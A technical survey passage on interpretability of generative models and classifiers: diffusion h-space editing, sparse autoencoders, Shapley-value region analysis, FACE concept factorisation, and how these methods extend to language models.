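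Adversarial losses are also used to train models other than GANs. Many diffusion models generate a compressed image, which an autoencoder's decoder turns into pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trains this decoder with pixel error, LPIPS and a GAN loss. The weight of the GAN loss is the size of the reconstruction gradient divided by the size of the adversarial gradient. The researchers chose a discriminator that kept the decoder from producing adversarial patches. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) treats adversarial training as established practice for such autoencoders, and *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) also includes adversarial terms.

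Discriminators also help make diffusion models faster. In distillation, researchers train a student network to do in one or a few steps what the original model does in many. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes GAN objectives as widely used for this purpose. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) instead adds a GAN loss to a diffusion model after its normal training.

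The adversarial loss is usually added to another objective, but *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trains a one-step student with an adversarial loss alone. The student starts from the weights of SDXL, a large text-to-image diffusion model, and reaches an FID of 11.03, better than the original multi-step model.

ROAD trains its student much like a GAN, but the student has no compact latent vector. Its random input is noise in the shape of a compressed image. In Schaerf's example, a compressed image is 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, while StyleGAN's latent vector has 512. Adversarial training and a compact latent vector are therefore separate design choices, and GAN interpretability has relied heavily on the compact vector.

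### What replaces the latent vector in a diffusion model

A diffusion model runs its network many times for one image, and each run produces new activations. Schaerf examined which parts of the process behave like a GAN's latent space. The initial noise mainly affects composition, and a moderate change to it can produce a completely different picture. The text prompt strongly influences the image, but its representation isn't organised visually. For example, the model drew the interior of a room when given a point between the representations of a dog and an astronomer riding a horse.

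Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed a better candidate, h-space, in 2023. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small grid and then enlarges it. H-space consists of the activations where the grid is smallest. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) lists linearity and consistency across denoising steps among h-space's useful properties, but notes that the activations depend on the step and the random seed.

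To edit an image, one adds an offset Δh_t at each step t to the activations at the U-Net's narrowest point. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) examines a face model in which these activations form an 8 × 8 grid with 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers per step. With 50 steps, a full offset would contain about 1.6 million numbers. The activations don't fully determine the image, which also depends on the initial noise and on information that skip connections carry past the narrowest point.

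*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an earlier search that resembles SeFa. It looks for the change v to a partly denoised image x_t that has the largest effect on h-space:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \lVert J_t\, v\rVert, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

SeFa could use one fixed matrix for every image, but J_t differs between images and steps, so the method that uses J_t finds local directions and averages them to get a global one. The average is useful only if the local directions are similar. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) gives a reason for caution. It found that distances between colours match human perception in StyleGAN's latent space but not in the diffusion models' latent spaces.

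In a more recent experiment, Schaerf and coworkers generated two images in parallel and copied one layer's activations from one generation to the other. They found separate layers for structure, content, and surface details such as colour. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the most important layers came before the bottleneck, while in SDXL they were in the bottleneck and just after it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux also have specialised layers, but they use transformers instead of a U-Net, so they have no such bottleneck. StyleGAN's layers specialise too, but a single vector w can control them all.

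*SliderSpace* (2025) replaces directions in a latent space with small trained changes to the model's weights, one for each direction. Its main experiments use a four-step version of SDXL. It can find 64 directions for a concept in under two hours on one A100 GPU, while GANSpace needed about two minutes on a desktop computer, though for a much smaller generator. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the directions, but someone still has to check that each label fits.

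A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in the activations of a layer. It rewrites the activations x at one position as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary D:

$$x \approx Dz + b, \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant vector, and R(z) penalises using many entries at once. If x has 512 numbers, the dictionary might have 8,192 entries, with perhaps 20 active at any position. This could separate the meanings of a unit that responds to both sofas and ceilings, because the unit can take part in a different dictionary entry for each. Researchers have also trained such autoencoders on diffusion models. There, the counterpart of the GAN's latent vector is a list of active features for every position and step, so an edit has to specify where and when to change a feature.

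Liu and colleagues study how regions of a diffusion model's latent space affect each other. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint effect between its contributors. For region i out of a set N of K regions, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where v(S) is the effect of the regions in S together. Suppose region A alone has an effect of 2, region B alone has 1, and both together have 5. A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3. B's value is 2.

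Calculating this exactly requires evaluating every possible subset of regions, and 20 regions have more than a million subsets. Liu and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations to the order of the number of regions times the number of samples, so 20 regions with 100 samples each would need about 2,000. They report 30 to 55% better local editing of real images than existing methods. Their approach replaces the latent vector with a set of regions and their interactions, which suits edits to a mouth or an eye better than edits to age or lighting. Their claim to have built the first interpretable diffusion framework with separate semantic controls is doubtful, given the earlier work on h-space.

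### Finding concepts inside a classifier

Methods without a generator can also discover which concepts a classifier uses. ACE (2019) cuts photographs into segments and groups those that produce similar activations. CRAFT (2023) instead factorises the activations of image crops, and can split a broad concept into narrower ones. Both illustrate a concept with pieces of real photographs, so they aren't limited to objects a GAN can draw, but they can't show the same photograph with a concept added or removed.

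Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, point out that these methods look for concepts without checking whether the classifier uses them. Their method collects the activations of n images of one class in a table A, with one row per image, and approximates it as a product of two tables without negative numbers:

$$A \approx UW^T$$

Each column of W is a concept, and U records how much of each concept every image contains. If "fur" is (2, 1, 0) and "ears" is (0, 0, 1), an image with activations (4, 2, 1) contains 2 units of fur and 1 of ears.

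An approximation can be close and still change the classifier's decision. If a class has a weight of 100 on one activation, an error of 0.05 there shifts its logit by 5. In a contest between two classes that were tied, this changes the probability from 0.5 to 0.993. FACE therefore adds a penalty for changes in the prediction:

$$\min_{U,W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^T\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^T)\big)$$

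h is the rest of the classifier, and KL compares its class probabilities before and after the approximation. With CRAFT, the classifier recognised only 40% of "train" images from the approximated activations, although it had classified all the originals correctly. With FACE, it recognised all of them.

The researchers compared FACE with CRAFT and ICE, an earlier factorisation method, using 25 concepts per class. The deletion score is high if accuracy falls quickly when they remove the most important concepts. The insertion score is high if accuracy recovers quickly when they add those concepts to a blank representation. These are the results for ResNet-34, a standard image classifier:

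| Images | Method | Prediction change (KL) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

FACE's lower KL divergence is expected, since its training minimises that quantity. The deletion scores are better evidence. Unlike VisCoIN's faithfulness score, they don't depend on how well a generator rebuilds a photograph. But removing a concept can leave activations that no real photograph would produce.

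Bhusal and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that the total difference between the two sets of class probabilities is at most √(2 KL). With the ImageNet KL value of 0.220, this bound is 0.66, so the probability of a single class could still change by 0.33 on average. The guarantee is much stronger for CelebA, where the same calculation gives 0.10.

The penalty also doesn't make the concepts unique, because both terms depend on U and W only through their product. The activations (4, 2, 1) are also the sum of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1), so "fur" and "fur with ears" explain that image as well as "fur" and "ears" do. If every image in the class contains at least as much fur as ears, both pairs of concepts get the same score. The researchers present agreement with the classifier's predictions as a way to narrow down the possible concepts. This does rule out some approximations,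 but it doesn't distinguish between two that have the same product.

For grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. The classifier may use those features, but Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people understand FACE's concepts. FACE also works only on convolutional networks and describes whole classes rather than single images.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that each concept needs two directions, one to detect it and one to change it. Suppose an activation is αs + βd, where α is the amount of the concept, β is unrelated variation, s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1). The dot product of the activation with the detector w = (1, −1) is exactly α. But an edit to add the concept should move along s, because w equals 2s − d and moving along it would also change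 β.

This has a consequence for GANs, because InterFaceGAN uses the same vector to separate faces with and without glasses and to add glasses. The paper estimates the direction for changing a concept as

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{cov}[x,\, w^T x]}{\text{var}[w^T x]} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^T \Sigma w}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For a GAN's standard normal input, Σ is the identity matrix, so ŝ and w point the same way. In StyleGAN's W space, the numbers can be correlated, so the best direction for detecting glasses need not be the best one for adding them.

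### Carrying the methods over to language models

The search for concept directions began with word vectors, and both *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* and Bojanowski and colleagues compare DCGAN's arithmetic with them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) lists evidence for directions for lighting and facial characteristics in vision models, and for the refusal of unsafe requests and relations between subjects and objects in language models. Sparse autoencoders apply to both kinds of model because they need only activations.

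Researchers can also intervene on a language model by adding a direction to its activations or setting a feature to zero, as GAN Dissection did with units, but the effect is harder to observe. A language model gives each possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. Suppose "good" has 0.50 and "bad" has 0.30, and an edit changes these to 0.41 and 0.39. If the model always writes the most probable token, the text stays the same. A slightly stronger edit replaces the word, and everything after it may then change, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. In a GAN, a small edit usually changes the picture gradually, and keeping the rest of the latent vector fixed keeps most of the picture fixed.

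One way to avoid this problem is to measure probabilities on a fixed text instead of comparing two generated texts. The fall from 0.50 to 0.41 can be computed exactly, without a segmentation network. This makes the average causal effect easier to measure than in a GAN, as long as the outcome is a particular word. An outcome like "more polite" can take thousands of forms, so people or another model have to judge many complete answers. Side effects are also harder to find than in images. A person can see at a glance that an edit for age has added glasses, but has to read a long answer to find an unexpected change of opinion.

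Straight directions may not be enough to represent every concept in either field. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites days of the week as a concept that needs more than one dimension. A straight line never leads from Sunday back to Monday. The paper also finds that standard sparse autoencoders are bad at handling hierarchies such as "animal" with "dog" beneath it.

MP-SAE, a sparse autoencoder, chooses features one at a time. It picks the dictionary entry that best matches the activations, subtracts that entry's contribution and repeats the search on what remains. For the activations (4, 3), the entry (0.6, 0.8) matches better than (1, 0) because the dot products are 4.8 and 4. Subtracting 4.8 times the chosen entry leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is perpendicular to that entry, so the next choice captures part of the activations that the first did not. On artificial data with a known hierarchy,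 MP-SAE recovered the structure within and between levels, which standard sparse autoencoders did not.

The researchers also applied MP-SAE to CLIP, which represents images and text together, and found structure shared by the two. If a feature responds to both photographs and captions, people can look at the photographs to get a first idea of what it means in text. This does not work for language models trained only on text, or for concepts that cannot be photographed, such as sarcasm.
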